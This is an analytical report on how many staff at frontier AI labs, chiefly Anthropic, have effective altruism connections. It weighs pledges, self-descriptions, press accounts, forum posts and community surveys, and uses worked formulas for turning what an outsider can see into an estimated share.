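# How many frontier AI lab staff have effective altruism connections: the evidence

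## What counts as an effective altruism connection, and which staff are counted

Effective altruism (EA) is a philanthropic and intellectual movement whose members use evidence and reasoning to find the ways of helping others that do the most good per unit of money or time. Members helped found, fund and staff some of today's frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable general AI models (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI). There is no agreed figure for the share of people at those labs who have ties to the movement, or for how much larger that share is on safety and policy teams.

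None of the five labs publishes a figure for how many of its staff have effective altruism (EA) connections. Press accounts tend to say "many". Forlini (2026), for example, writes in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* that many adherents have gone to work at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Meta and xAI come up less often. Turning "many" into a percentage requires defining an EA connection and deciding which staff to include in the total, and people do both differently. Even for Anthropic, which has the most extensive public record, Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* describes the web of EA ties as "challenging to fully map".

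### The movement and its organisations

The movement took shape at Oxford. In 2009 the philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill helped found Giving What We Can, whose members take the 10% Pledge, a public, non-binding promise to give at least a tenth of their income to effective charities. 80,000 Hours, which offers free career advice, followed in 2011. It now believes that the most pressing problems are mainly ones that AI could create, so a reader who follows its advice may well apply to a lab. According to Giving What We Can's *What is effective altruism?*, people from the two groups founded the Centre for Effective Altruism in 2012 and coined the movement's name in the process. The Centre runs the EA Global conferences.

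The largest funder of EA causes is Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. It was set up by GiveWell, a charity evaluator that Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld started in 2007, and the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. The movement's other major donor was Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, collapsed amid fraud in November 2022. The grants he had promised fell through, and the scandal gave people a reason to drop the EA label.

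MacAskill's chapter *The Definition of Effective Altruism* starts from the point that a debate about EA needs agreement on what EA is. Giving What We Can describes EA as working out how to do the most good with limited resources, using evidence and careful reasoning, and then acting on the answer. This definition identifies an activity but doesn't settle who belongs to EA, because people can do both parts without having heard the term, or use the term without doing either. The workable rule is to call someone EA-connected if they have at least one documented tie to EA, and to name the tie each time.

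### Ties, from strong to weak

A tie to effective altruism is strong if a person with no interest in the movement would be unlikely to have it. By that test, self-identification is the strongest tie. For example, Ben Mann, one of Anthropic's seven co-founders, published a blog post in 2019 titled "Why I now identify as an Effective Altruist". Self-identification can become outdated, and Mann's post is evidence of how he identified in 2019. Self-identified effective altruists, people who have said in public or in a survey that they are effective altruists, are a narrower group than the EA-connected.

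The 10% Pledge is nearly as good a sign of a connection. Transformer lists three signers at Anthropic: Dario Amodei, the chief executive, Jack Clark, another co-founder, and Amanda Askell, an early employee. Signers promise to give away a tenth of their income every year, which should deter people who are only curious, but nobody enforces the promise. Signers also may not consider themselves effective altruists. Shultz (2026) recounts with some exasperation, in *With Anthropic’s IPO, Effective Altruism Is Ascendant. Which Is Bad*, that Amodei has said he does not consider himself one.

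A past job at an EA organisation is a commitment of time rather than money. Carlsmith (2025), in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, describes joining the funder full-time at the start of 2019 and leaving in the autumn of 2025 to help design the character of Claude, Anthropic's AI model. Someone who spent almost seven years researching which causes deserve funding chose that work deliberately. An accountant's years at the same organisation would be much weaker evidence of a connection to effective altruism.

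Grants and fellowships are weaker evidence, because the choice is partly the funder's. Coefficient Giving has acknowledged that it holds a concentrated share of philanthropic funding for AI safety, so a young researcher in that field who needs a grant has few other places to ask. Transformer discloses that Coefficient is its primary funder. If indirect funding counted, every reporter on its staff would be EA-connected, regardless of their views on the movement.

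Attending an EA event is weaker evidence still, because people go for many reasons. Three of the Anthropic employees who registered for an EA conference in San Francisco in early 2026 were recruiters, who may have registered only because the company expected to find good candidates there.

Another kind of connection is through friends, housemates and spouses. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, is married to Karnofsky, and Askell used to be married to MacAskill. These ties establish that a person has heard the ideas at length, but not that they agree with them. They are also easy to confuse with ties to the AI safety community, which overlaps with EA but includes many people outside it. Karnofsky, for example, has said that many Anthropic employees are "socially integrated" into that community.

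Loose wording can erase all of these distinctions. Shultz puts Anthropic's newly rich staff into one group of people who are openly effective altruists, are hiding it, or are "at least EA-curious". That is fair enough in a polemic, but the category can't be used for a count, because no evidence could show that a given employee was not hiding it.

### Why worry about AI is not a tie

The weakest connection on the scale is a shared belief that advanced AI could be catastrophic, which isn't enough to identify someone as an effective altruist. *Effective altruism in depth*, the movement's own introduction, lists helping to create the field of AI alignment research among its examples of EA at work, and Forlini reports that many adherents took up AI safety because they feared for humanity's survival. But even if many effective altruists worry about AI, they could be a small share of the people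 who do.

Concern about AI risk is now too common to count as an effective altruism (EA) connection. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 73% of American adults were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. The concern is just as easy to find inside the labs. In July 2026, staff of rival companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement that asks the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for deliberately pacing AI development. The programmer Simon Willison puts the number of signers at 1,324. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) lists signers including Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao and Anca Dragan, who leads safety and alignment at Google DeepMind. If signing the statement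 counted as an EA tie, Zhao would be EA-connected for that reason alone.

An effective altruism connection also doesn't imply a belief that AI will kill everyone. Olvera (2026), who came to the movement through a book and a 2017 conference, says in *Effective Altruism is about asking questions* that many of its members, including some in AI safety, do not believe this. A count based on dire beliefs about AI would leave them out and include much of the general public.

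### Counted against whom

The percentage of staff with EA connections also depends on which staff are counted, and the possible groups vary enormously in size. The smallest group anyone uses is the founders, followed by the early staff. Nolan (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, reports that most of Anthropic's first employees came from the AI safety community and many from EA, but they were a small group, and the company now employs more than 5,000 people. A third option is to count only safety and policy teams (staff who work on alignment, interpretability, evaluations, safeguards, governance or public policy), which matter most for questions about influence over safety decisions.

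"Technical staff" is an imprecise category. Fortune (2025) reported that when Anthropic hired Karnofsky, a philanthropist and AI safety researcher, to help craft its safety strategy, it made him a member of the "technical staff". Another option is to count people with power. Palazzolo's *Anthropic*, an organisation chart for the news site The Information, shows 64 of them at a company that then had about 3,000 employees, but the 64 include outside directors, such as Reed Hastings of Netflix, who are not staff.

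For Google DeepMind and Meta, the share of staff with EA connections also depends on whether the total is the lab's staff or the whole company's, since each lab is part of a much larger business. For example, Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026) reported that more than 160 people from Google and more than 40 from OpenAI had signed a letter about military uses of AI, which was unrelated to EA. Google's parent, Alphabet, had nearly 200,000 employees, and OpenAI had an estimated workforce of under 10,000. The signers were therefore less than 0.1% of Alphabet but at least 0.4% of OpenAI, although Google supplied four times as many names. Most of Alphabet's employees do not work on frontier models, and a similar count divided by Google DeepMind's staff alone would give a very different share.

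To illustrate the combined effect, suppose a lab has 1,000 staff, of whom 60 have some documented EA tie and 20 of those 60 call themselves effective altruists. The groups below overlap; for instance, the founders are among the first 40 employees.

| Group | Size | With any documented tie | Self-identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founders | 5 | 4 (80%) | 1 (20%) |
| First 40 employees | 40 | 20 (50%) | 8 (20%) |
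| Safety and policy teams | 100 | 30 (30%) | 12 (12%) |
| Technical staff | 500 | 50 (10%) | 16 (3.2%) |
| Everyone | 1,000 | 60 (6%) | 20 (2%) |

A critic could correctly write that four in five of the company's leaders have EA ties, and its press office could correctly reply that 2% of its employees are effective altruists.

### From a visible sign to a share

Even with both choices made, nobody can look up the answer. What an outsider can see are indicators, such as a name on a list of pledgers or a conference registration, and every indicator misses some people and may wrongly include others. Let *p* be the true share of staff who are EA-connected. Let *d* be the detection rate, the share of EA-connected staff whom the indicator picks up, and *f* the false-positive rate, the share of all other staff whom it picks up by mistake. The share an observer sees, *o*, is then

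o = d·p + f·(1 − p)

The first term covers connected people who show up and the second covers unconnected people who show up anyway. Solving for the true share gives

p = (o − f) / (d − f)

provided that *d* is larger than *f*. (Epidemiologists use the same correction to get from positive test results to the number of people who have a disease.)

In a lab of 1,000 people where 10% have a connection, an indicator with a detection rate of 20% and a false-positive rate of 1% would pick up 20 of the 100 connected staff and 9 of the 900 others. The observed share would be 2.9%, less than a third of the true share, and nearly a third of the 29 people counted would have no connection. Solving the formula for the true share gives (2.9 − 1) / (20 − 1), or 10%.

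That calculation works because the example supplies *d* and *f*. In practice somebody has to guess them, and the estimate depends heavily on the guesses. If the observed share stays at 2.9% and the false-positive rate at 1%, lowering the detection rate from 20% to 10% raises the estimate from 10% to 21%, while a detection rate of 40% lowers it to 4.9%. If the detection rate stays at 20%, a false-positive rate of 2% instead of 1% halves the estimate to 5%.

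The formula also shows why worry about AI is a poor indicator of EA connections. Suppose 95% of EA-connected staff are worried, along with 73% of the rest, which is the Quinnipiac figure, used here for lack of a better one. If 10% of a lab's staff were EA-connected, 75.2% of its staff would be worried. If 30% were, 79.6% would be worried. Tripling the EA-connected share therefore raises the result by 4.4 points, and a slightly different survey question could change it by as much.

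The observed share can sometimes serve as a lower bound on the true share. If *f* is zero, the observed share is *d* times *p* and cannot exceed the true share. With a few false positives, it is still a lower bound as long as they number fewer than the connected people the indicator missed. In the worked example, the indicator missed 80 connected people and wrongly included 9, so 2.9% is a lower bound. A small count is less reliable as a lower bound when connections are rarer. At a lab where the true share is only 1%, the same indicator would show about 1.2%, which is too high.

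Whether *f* is zero depends on what *p* measures. If a pledge itself counts as an EA connection, a genuine pledge by a current employee is never a false positive, and errors come only from mistakes such as confusing two people with the same name or counting someone who has left. If *p* is the share of staff who identify as effective altruists, Dario Amodei's pledge is a false positive, because he does not identify as one.

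The detection rate is harder to estimate. One could check how many staff already known to be effective altruists appear on the pledge list, but people who are open about one tie are probably open about others, so this would overestimate *d* and underestimate *p*. There is also no reason to expect *d* to be the same at every lab. Suppose that 10% of staff are EA-connected at each of two labs, that 40% of those connected staff have signed a public pledge at the first lab and 20% at the second, and that there are no false positives. Counting pledges would give 4% at the first lab and 2% at the second.

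## What journalists, companies and insiders have said

Nobody who knows the staff appears to have publicly reported how many are effective altruists, which would spare outsiders from guessing at detection rates. The few numbers in circulation are guesses, and some are about money rather than people. The statements that reporters, executives and employees have made since 2023 differ a good deal in their value as evidence, because some speakers worked at the company while others had only read about it, and "many" sometimes refers to something other than staff.

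### Anthropic and OpenAI in 2023

After visiting Anthropic for a July 2023 New York Times feature, Kevin Roose wrote that all the major AI labs and safety research organisations contained "some trace of effective altruism's influence", and that many had believers on their staff. "Many" refers to organisations, so a lab with two effective altruists among thousands of employees would count.

Roose was more specific about Anthropic, where some staff used EA-inflected jargon such as "x-risk" (existential risk, a threat to humanity's survival) and some wore EA conference merchandise to the office. He found the ties between the company and EA organisations hard to keep track of. One was that Luke Muehlhauser, a senior programme officer at Open Philanthropy, then sat on Anthropic's board. The merchandise is decent evidence that its wearers had attended EA conferences, but the jargon is weaker evidence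 because people throughout AI safety use it. Roose also found dread to be a dominant theme of his conversations, which shows worry about AI rather than ties to EA.

Later that month, Dario Amodei denied being an effective altruist on a New York Times podcast, a denial Shultz recounts. He also said he was "very sympathetic to a lot of it". Amodei is the best authority on what he calls himself, but he was speaking only for himself.

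In November 2023 four of OpenAI's directors voted out its chief executive, Sam Altman, who returned within days. Much of the press coverage focused on two of the four, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, because both had ties to EA organisations. Neither worked for OpenAI, so their ties are not evidence about its staff.

It isn't settled that EA explains Altman's dismissal. In March 2025, people were still arguing about it in the replies to *Anthropic is not being consistently candid about their connection to EA*, a post on the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site. One commenter thought Altman's conduct towards the board was reason enough to fire him, and added that the vote to remove him had needed Adam D'Angelo, who was not an effective altruist as far as the commenter knew. Another replied that by the time Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, had switched to Altman's side,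 both camps saw the fight as a referendum on EA and AI safety.

More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned. The remaining tenth is not an upper limit on the share of staff with EA ties, because employees with those ties had the same reasons as their colleagues to want the company and the value of their shares to survive. Even Sutskever, who had voted to dismiss Altman, signed the letter.

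Google DeepMind comes up only in sweeping statements like Roose's and Forlini's. No reporter seems to have described Meta or xAI staff in these terms.

### The 2025 dispute over candour

Fortune reported in February 2025 that Anthropic had hired Karnofsky. The company had not announced it, but he had updated his LinkedIn profile and a spokesperson confirmed that he had joined in January. In a Wired profile of Anthropic a month later, Daniela Amodei, Karnofsky's wife, said when asked about EA that she was not the expert on it, didn't "identify with that terminology", and had the impression it was "a bit of an outdated term". Askell said she had met effective altruists at the company, "but it's not a theme of the organization or anything". Wired added that many others also remained engaged with EA, but gave no number.

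A pseudonymous user replied on 30 March with the EA Forum post, whose title borrows the phrase OpenAI's board had used about Altman. The user listed nine items:

- Dario Amodei's early signature of the 10% Pledge, his guest post for GiveWell's blog, and the group house he had shared with Karnofsky;
- Askell's own early signature;
- "many early and senior employees" who identified as effective altruists or had worked for EA organisations;
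- the three members of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body with formal powers over the company, who were Zach Robinson, head of the Centre for Effective Altruism, Neil Buddy Shah, formerly of GiveWell, and Kanika Bahl, whose charity GiveWell had long funded;
- early investments by Moskovitz, Bankman-Fried and Jaan Tallinn, three of the movement's largest funders;
- the company's hiring of a lead for "model welfare", the possible interests of AI systems themselves;
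- Daniela Amodei's recollection on a podcast that her brother was a GiveWell fan by about 2008;
- the co-founders' promise to give away 80% of their equity;
- a company value about maximising good outcomes for humanity in the long run.

Only the third item is about the staff in general. It has no count, and it merges two ties, calling oneself an effective altruist and having once worked for an EA organisation. The other eight concern founders, one early employee, trustees, investors and company policy. They are good evidence that Anthropic and the EA movement have a close history.

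The poster's best argument was that the quotes would lead someone who knew nothing about Anthropic to imagine a company like Google, where an employee might occasionally meet an effective altruist in the cafeteria. Several commenters found it particularly hard to accept Amodei's statement that she was not an expert. Her 2017 wedding website, which Shultz also quotes, described the couple as "both excited about effective altruism". One of the more careful critics in the thread did not object to her dropping the label, since people can change what they identify as, but he thought the answers played down a past association.

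The defence also had good points. One commenter distinguished belonging to a social community from wanting to do good, and argued that Amodei and Askell had honestly denied the first. The pledges were more than ten years old, and at least one other early signer had since become publicly disillusioned with the movement. Bahl had worked in global health before EA existed, and a charity does not become Catholic because its donors are. Another commenter distinguished a company that happens to be full of Mormons from one that calls itself a Mormon company. The most charitable reading of Askell's remark is that a firm can employ a great many effective altruists without EA being its theme.

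Amodei's line about expertise is difficult to defend, although a spouse's career doesn't make anyone an expert. There is no good reason to doubt her claim that she doesn't use the label. But neither side gave even a rough estimate of the share of staff who are effective altruists. Askell's statement would be true if 2% of her colleagues were effective altruists, and it could still be true if 30% were. Her main defender in the thread said he did not know the percentage.

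The most useful testimony came from a commenter who worked at Anthropic and could describe colleagues from daily contact. This person identified as an effective altruist and knew "many other employees who do". They called the company "vastly more EA-flavored than almost any other large company", though vastly less so than actual EA organisations, and thought that the quotes gave a misleading picture on their own. However, an effective altruist who posts on the EA Forum probably knows more of the effective altruists at work than the average employee does. The comparison with other large companies is also weak evidence of a high share, because effective altruists are so rare in most of them that a few per cent would stand out.

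Amodei later gave TIME a milder answer, comparing her position to that of people who overlap with a political ideology in some ways but have no affiliation. *anormative's quick takes* contrasted this with the Wired quote and called it a notable change. The first answer had been ridiculed, and other forum users debated whether the new one was more honest or just better public relations. Her marriage, her donations in her twenties and her brother's pledge were the same on both dates, so anyone measuring the company's EA ties by its president's statements would have recorded a change that hadn't occurred.

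### Karnofsky's remark about the safety community

In February 2026 Anthropic released a new version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it will manage the risks of increasingly capable models. Karnofsky, who had led the work, wrote in a post titled *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that "a lot of our employees are socially integrated into the AI safety community". He presented the post as his own views, not Anthropic's.

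Karnofsky was discussing a conflict of interest. The policy calls for independent bodies to review Anthropic's safety claims and requires them to have no financial interest in the company. According to Transformer, he noted that those employees could become major donors to the kinds of non-profits that might do the reviews.

Karnofsky was in an excellent position to know, given his job and his long-standing ties to the company's leaders. He is also less likely to have exaggerated, because the fact was awkward to admit. But he was talking about social ties to the AI safety community, and did not say that these employees were effective altruists, agreed with EA or gave money to its causes. He also didn't say what share of employees had such ties, and his argument would hold even if the share were small. A few dozen early employees with enough stock could supply most of a small non-profit's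 budget, even if the other several thousand gave nothing.

### The critics' evidence

Writers hostile to the movement have been more willing to describe the staff as a whole, but much of their evidence concerns the leadership. *The cult that wants to give human rights to robots* (Orlowski, 2026) starts from a newspaper profile of Askell and treats the constitution that Anthropic wrote for its Claude models as an expression of EA's agenda. *Anthropic Branded Itself as the Ethical AI Company* (Tangermann, 2026) describes the company as "born out of the effective altruist movement". That claim is about the company's origin, and it is simplified, since the founders came directly from OpenAI. Former employees told Nolan that the group left mainly because it distrusted OpenAI's leadership on safety.

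Anthropic's stock market flotation on 19 November 2026 made many of its employees rich, at least on paper, and prompted two pieces the next day. In *Effective Altruism’s big payday*, the philosopher Kathleen Stock (2026) wrote that being an effective altruist "is not compulsory at Anthropic — but it probably helps". She cites the leaders' ties to effective altruism, what Dario Amodei has written about giving by founders and staff, newspaper reporting, and the memoir of one former employee, Ivan Vendrov.

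Only the memoir bears on whether EA helps a person get hired. In *Some Memories of Early Anthropic* (2026), Vendrov recalls a recruiter asking whether he would like to pledge two-thirds of his equity to charity. He said yes, and found it "a bit ambiguous" whether the job offer depended on his answer. If recruiters favoured people who agreed, they would have selected for generosity, and some of those people would have been effective altruists. But this is Vendrov's impression of one conversation, in or around October 2022, and the recruiter asked about donating, which people of any outlook can do.

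The memoir also has a scene that weakens Stock's case. Over lunch, when the office had about forty people, someone said they were all there because of x-risk. Vendrov's teammate disagreed, saying that some of them just thought the technology was cool and wanted to build things with it. An awkward pause followed. So even then at least one person had come for other reasons, though the pause suggests it was unusual to say so. Neither speaker mentioned EA. Vendrov warns that he was junior, stayed for a few months, wrote little down and reconstructed the dialogue from memory.

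Shultz, whose newsletter Hard Reset covers the technology industry, gives more evidence for his claim that many of the new millionaires are effective altruists, secretly or otherwise, but most of it concerns the Amodeis. In a 2010 blog post, for example, Dario Amodei considered whether to give $10,000 to a group fighting adult tuberculosis or to one vaccinating African children, and weighed an adult's death against an infant's to decide. The post is convincing evidence that Amodei reasoned as effective altruists do, but it can't be evidence about people he hired a decade later.

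Shultz's evidence about the staff concerns charitable giving. Anthropic encourages new hires to commit equity to charity, and Jasmine Sun, who spoke to dozens of employees for the New York Times, found that talk about the flotation was usually about where to donate the shares. The most relevant item is a TechCrunch report that some employees had suggested they would give to EA-oriented organisations, which connects staff to the movement, though how many is unclear. Sun's findings show that charity is a common topic at Anthropic, but someone planning a large gift to a university or a church would also have joined in. Stock cites the same article by Sun, so Shultz's and Stock's columns should not count as independent confirmation of each other.

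### Fortune on the factions

Eight days later, Fortune published Nolan's account of a culture clash at Anthropic, under a headline that mentions effective altruists and "IPO hopefuls", people looking forward to the company going public. These groups can overlap, because an effective altruist who has promised most of her shares to charity also has reason to hope for a high share price.

Nolan's sources on the company's struggle to keep its safety-conscious culture were three former employees and two people familiar with the company. Her wording, that "most" early employees came from AI safety and "many" from EA, is more careful than the critics'. "Many" could mean a third or a tenth rather than more than half, and Nolan presumably had a reason for not using "most" twice. Her claim about the early employees is easy to believe, because people in an office of forty have some idea of all their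 colleagues' backgrounds, which no former employee could have for a workforce of 5,000.

### The numbers in circulation

Transformer comes closest to publishing a headcount. After naming three signers of the 10% Pledge at Anthropic, its article says that "dozens, if not hundreds" of other employees have "almost certainly" signed it too. The article cites no source, so this appears to be an informed guess. The range is also very wide, since in a company of 3,000, three dozen signers would be 1.2% of the staff and 300 would be 10%.

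A commenter on the 2025 EA Forum post thought that "EA-aligned" equity in Anthropic might be worth $5 billion to $30 billion or more. Investors valued the company at $61.5 billion at the time, so the range runs from about 8% to 49% of it. An article could easily misreport these percentages as shares of the staff. The total may include equity held by outside investors such as Moskovitz and Tallinn, and the founders own a great deal. Forbes later estimated that each of the seven founders held about 1.8%, or 12.6% together, so if they all count as EA-aligned, their equity alone exceeds the bottom of the range.

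In another online discussion, someone supposed that employees owned at most $50 billion of Anthropic's shares and effective altruists at most $20 billion. The second figure is 40% of the first, but the writer introduced both as random numbers based on no research.

### Who gets interviewed, and who gains from the label

Reporters who cover Anthropic mostly want to hear about its founders and its safety work, and few ask to meet its sales staff. In the imaginary lab of 1,000 people from earlier, 30 of the 100 safety and policy staff have a documented EA tie, as do 30 of the other 900, for a total of 6%. A reporter who interviews ten safety and policy staff and five others should expect to meet about three people with ties, or 21% of those interviewed. She could honestly write that "many" of the people she met had EA connections.

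People who apply the label often have something to gain from it. Forlini's headline calls EA Trump's "AI villain", and a company lobbying in Washington would rather its competitor had that reputation. One commenter on the 2025 post expected companies such as OpenAI to use the movement's financial ties to Anthropic. Critics of EA get a more alarming story if the newly rich staff are all adherents. Effective altruists have reasons to count generously too, because a larger number means more donors for their charities and more credit for the company's successes.

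Anthropic has the opposite incentive, and so do some of its opponents in AI safety. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan that Anthropic was "absolutely not the voice of the AI safety community". More than 100 people protested outside its headquarters on the day it went public. The Anthropic employee who commented in 2025 noted that much of the company's strongest opposition also comes from people associated with EA. It is therefore a mistake to treat "EA" and "pro-Anthropic" as the same thing.

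### Avoiding the label after FTX

Bankman-Fried was the best-known effective altruist when his exchange collapsed, and he had invested in Anthropic. According to the TIME article that anormative discusses, the EA label has been a "lightning rod" since then. Even Shultz, who thinks the Amodeis are "full of it", considers them smart to keep their distance from EA. A commenter on the 2025 post who called himself a proud EA described a tragedy of the commons in which each person avoids the name in case of another scandal, and the movement loses the members who would reflect best on it. Others thought the caution excessive because hardly anyone outside the movement has heard of it. One guessed that perhaps 20% of people in the technology industry would recognise the name.

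When people avoid the effective altruist label, the measured share of staff with EA ties can fall sharply even if the ties don't change. Suppose that 100 of a lab's 1,000 staff have documented ties to EA, and that 60 of them publicly called themselves effective altruists before the scandal. If half of the 60 then stop, the share who self-identify falls from 6% to 3%, although nobody has left the company or withdrawn a pledge and 10% of the staff still have ties. Self-identification now detects 30% of the staff with ties, down from 60%. An analyst who kept using the old rate would divide 3% by 0.6 and conclude that 5% of the staff had ties, half the true figure.

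Avoiding the EA label may also further distort comparisons between labs by widening the differences in their detection rates. Journalists ask Anthropic's staff about EA far more often than they ask Google DeepMind's, so Anthropic's staff are probably under more pressure to drop the label.

Some people stopped calling themselves effective altruists because they stopped agreeing with the movement. Outsiders can't distinguish them from people who only changed their vocabulary, and Daniela Amodei's statements from 2017 and 2025 fit either explanation. An anonymous survey could separate the two by asking people what they think when nobody will quote them. Dated records, such as three years of employment at GiveWell, still show a past connection after an employee drops the label.

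## Forum profiles, community surveys and conference registrations

Lab employees who would not tell a reporter that they are effective altruists may still post on the EA Forum, answer the movement's survey or attend its conferences. They do these things for their own reasons, so the resulting records depend less than interviews do on how a company wants to look. But the records only cover people who take part in the community, so they could miss someone who spent three years at GiveWell but dislikes conferences.

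### Counting forum profiles

EA Forum users often say in their profiles where they work. Rohin Shah, for example, describes himself as a research scientist on DeepMind's technical safety team who used to run EA groups at two American universities. His profile therefore includes both facts needed for a count, an employer and a tie to the movement.

Other people mention their employer only in passing. When Carlsmith announced his move to Anthropic on LessWrong, a discussion site about rationality and AI, one commenter said they also worked at Anthropic and held equity. A search of profiles would miss that, so a proper count has to include posts and comments.

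Nobody appears to have published a count of staff with EA ties based on forum profiles for any of the five labs. Making one would mean searching the EA Forum and LessWrong for the labs' names, matching each account to a person, merging duplicates, checking that the person still works at the lab, and dividing by the lab's headcount on the same date. Most of this is tedious, but the hard part is deciding which accounts show an EA tie. An account alone isn't enough, since journalists and critics of the movement have them too. A LessWrong account is even weaker evidence, because many people use the site to discuss AI and have no interest in charity. Having run a university EA group clearly counts as a tie, and so does a post in which the writer identifies as an effective altruist.

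A count of lab staff based on what people write on the EA Forum would come out low, mainly because most users hardly write anything. The Centre for Effective Altruism counted 11,419 people who logged in to the Forum in 2025, of whom only 1,798 read at least 20 posts and also wrote a post or comment. By a looser measure, about 4,400 of the 13,700 people who logged in during the year to August 2023 left a comment. The count would also miss readers who never log in. If a lab had 100 EA-connected staff, 50 of them logged in, a third of those 50 commented, and half of the commenters ever named their employer, the count would find about eight people.

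Some of the remaining staff are hard to count because they use pseudonyms. One pseudonymous participant in the 2025 argument about Anthropic's candour said they worked at the company. Anyone who believed this could add one person to the total, but couldn't check whether that person still worked there or was already on the list under a real name. Lab staff probably use pseudonyms more than most people, since their employers have secrets to keep. One forum user said they used a pseudonym partly because their job limited what they could say in public.

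Profiles also go out of date. One undated forum profile describes its owner as an operations generalist at Anthropic and a former president of a university EA group, who hopes to learn how to get the most out of a first job. It could have been written last month or several years ago. If the owner has since left Anthropic, the count includes someone it shouldn't. A student who writes a profile, loses interest in the forum and later joins OpenAI without updating it is wrongly left out. At a fast-growing lab, outdated profiles probably cause more current staff to be missed than former staff to be counted, because far more people have joined than left.

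### A self-description with a date

Ben Mann clearly and publicly described himself as an effective altruist in his post "Why I now identify as an Effective Altruist", which Transformer includes among Anthropic's EA ties. The "now" suggests that he hadn't always used the label. But he published the post in 2019, two years before he co-founded Anthropic.

Mann counts among the Anthropic staff who have ever called themselves effective altruists, but his post can't establish that he still calls himself one. A count of staff who have ever claimed the label loses people only when they leave the company, so it wouldn't change if every effective altruist at a lab renounced the movement tomorrow. Such a count is useful for learning where a lab's people came from, but much less useful for judging the movement's influence there now.

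People change how they describe themselves, as Daniela Amodei's statements from 2017 and 2025 show. Mann may no longer call himself an effective altruist, or he may be more enthusiastic about the movement than before.

With enough old self-descriptions, an analyst could adjust the count for people who have since dropped the label. If 5% of self-identified effective altruists gave it up each year, about 70% would still use it after seven years; at 10% a year, about 48% would. No one seems to have measured the rate for lab staff, and the FTX collapse makes a steady rate unlikely.

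### What the community surveys ask

The movement has surveyed itself since 2014. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation with its own roots in EA, ran the latest round, *EA Survey 2024*. It had 2,078 respondents, roughly 40% fewer than the 2022 round. Of these, 56.7% were employed full-time. 18.5% chose research as their main strategy for having an impact through their careers, and 15% chose earning to give, which means taking a well-paid job to donate.

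Answering "research" or "earning to give" doesn't reveal a respondent's employer. A safety researcher at Google DeepMind or a malaria specialist could choose the first, and an engineer at Meta or a banker could choose the second. The published series covers demographics, how people get involved, causes, community information and geography, but doesn't include a count of lab staff. Rethink Priorities' *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?*, a more recent analysis of the same survey, covers how respondents rank problems such as mental health and climate change, and doesn't include a count either.

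It is also unclear who the surveys miss. Rethink Priorities warns that nobody knows the community's true composition, and suspects that less engaged people are less likely to answer. Roughly three-quarters of 2022 survey respondents did not appear in the 2024 data under the same account or email address, although many of them may still be effective altruists. The San Francisco Bay Area, where several of the labs are based, accounts for a smaller share of respondents than it once did. Effective altruists there may have moved or left the community, or those with demanding jobs at AI companies may have stopped filling in surveys.

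Surveys about AI work are more relevant but don't establish how many lab staff have effective altruism connections. An online census of everyone interested in reducing catastrophic risks from AI invited people in engineering, governance, operations and research to describe themselves so that they could be matched with opportunities. The organisers had run a similar survey two years earlier and shared its results with more than 150 organisations and individuals who were hiring or looking for co-founders. Such a survey attracts people who want a new job and would tend to miss those happy at a lab.

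Two surveys in 2024 covered about 125 alignment researchers and 250 effective altruists. The researchers could name their employers, and at least one named each of OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic. None who answered the question named Google DeepMind or xAI. The published results list the employers but not the number of respondents at each. The survey of effective altruists was for people who did not do technical alignment work, so it left out many of those most likely to work at a lab.

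### From a share of the community to a share of a lab

Even a perfect survey of effective altruists would measure the wrong share. It might find that 2% of them work at a particular lab, which is not the same as finding that 2% of the lab's staff are effective altruists. (Most professional violinists own a violin, but most people who own a violin are not professional violinists.) Converting one share into the other requires the size of the community and the size of the lab:

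p = s·N / H

Here *N* is the number of effective altruists, *s* is the share of them who work at the lab, *H* is the lab's headcount, and *p* is the share of the lab's staff who are effective altruists. The top of the fraction is the number of effective altruists at the lab.

The most careful public estimate of *N* is old. Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2019* worked it out by comparing the number of respondents from several groups with the known or estimated size of each group:

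- 613 respondents said they were members of the EA Forum, which had 1,522 active accounts, so the survey had reached about 40% of them.
- 907 said they belonged to local EA groups, whose organisers put regular attendance at 2,124, which gives 43%.
- In an online workspace for staff of EA organisations, 11 of the 28 people who answered a poll had taken the survey, or 39%.

The three figures are surprisingly close, although all come from fairly committed people. The survey had 926 respondents who placed themselves in the top two of five engagement levels, which cover activities such as attending an EA Global conference or working at an EA organisation. Dividing 926 by 0.4 gives about 2,315 highly engaged effective altruists worldwide.

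People at the next level down have followed several articles, podcasts or events and sometimes consider EA principles in their decisions. The survey presumably reached a smaller share of them, but the exact share is a guess. There were about 2,400 of them if it reached 30%, and about 7,300 if it reached 10%. Allowing for this, Rethink Priorities estimated 6,500 active effective altruists in total, with a 90% interval of 4,700 to 10,000.

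The share of a lab's staff implied by a community survey depends on the size of the community and the lab's headcount. Suppose a new survey found that 2% of active effective altruists worked at a lab with 3,000 staff. If the community had 6,500 active members, that would be 130 people, or 4.3% of the lab. The share would be 3.1% if the community had 4,700 members and 6.7% if it had 10,000. At a lab with 1,000 staff, the same 130 people would be 13%.

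This method would work if a survey listed the five labs as possible employers. The 2019 survey asked about jobs at EA-aligned organisations, and 202 of the most engaged respondents said they had one. Rethink Priorities divided that number by a response rate of 0.4 and estimated that about 505 people did in total. The same calculation could be done for lab staff, although they may answer such surveys at a different rate from employees of EA charities.

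The community has probably grown since 2019 without becoming much larger. CEA sorts the people who use its programmes into tiers. In 2025 it put about 10,000 people at or above the tier for repeated engagement, and about 4,900 at or above the tier for people starting to act substantially on EA principles. These figures leave out effective altruists who don't use CEA's programmes, but they are of the same order of magnitude as the 2019 figures.

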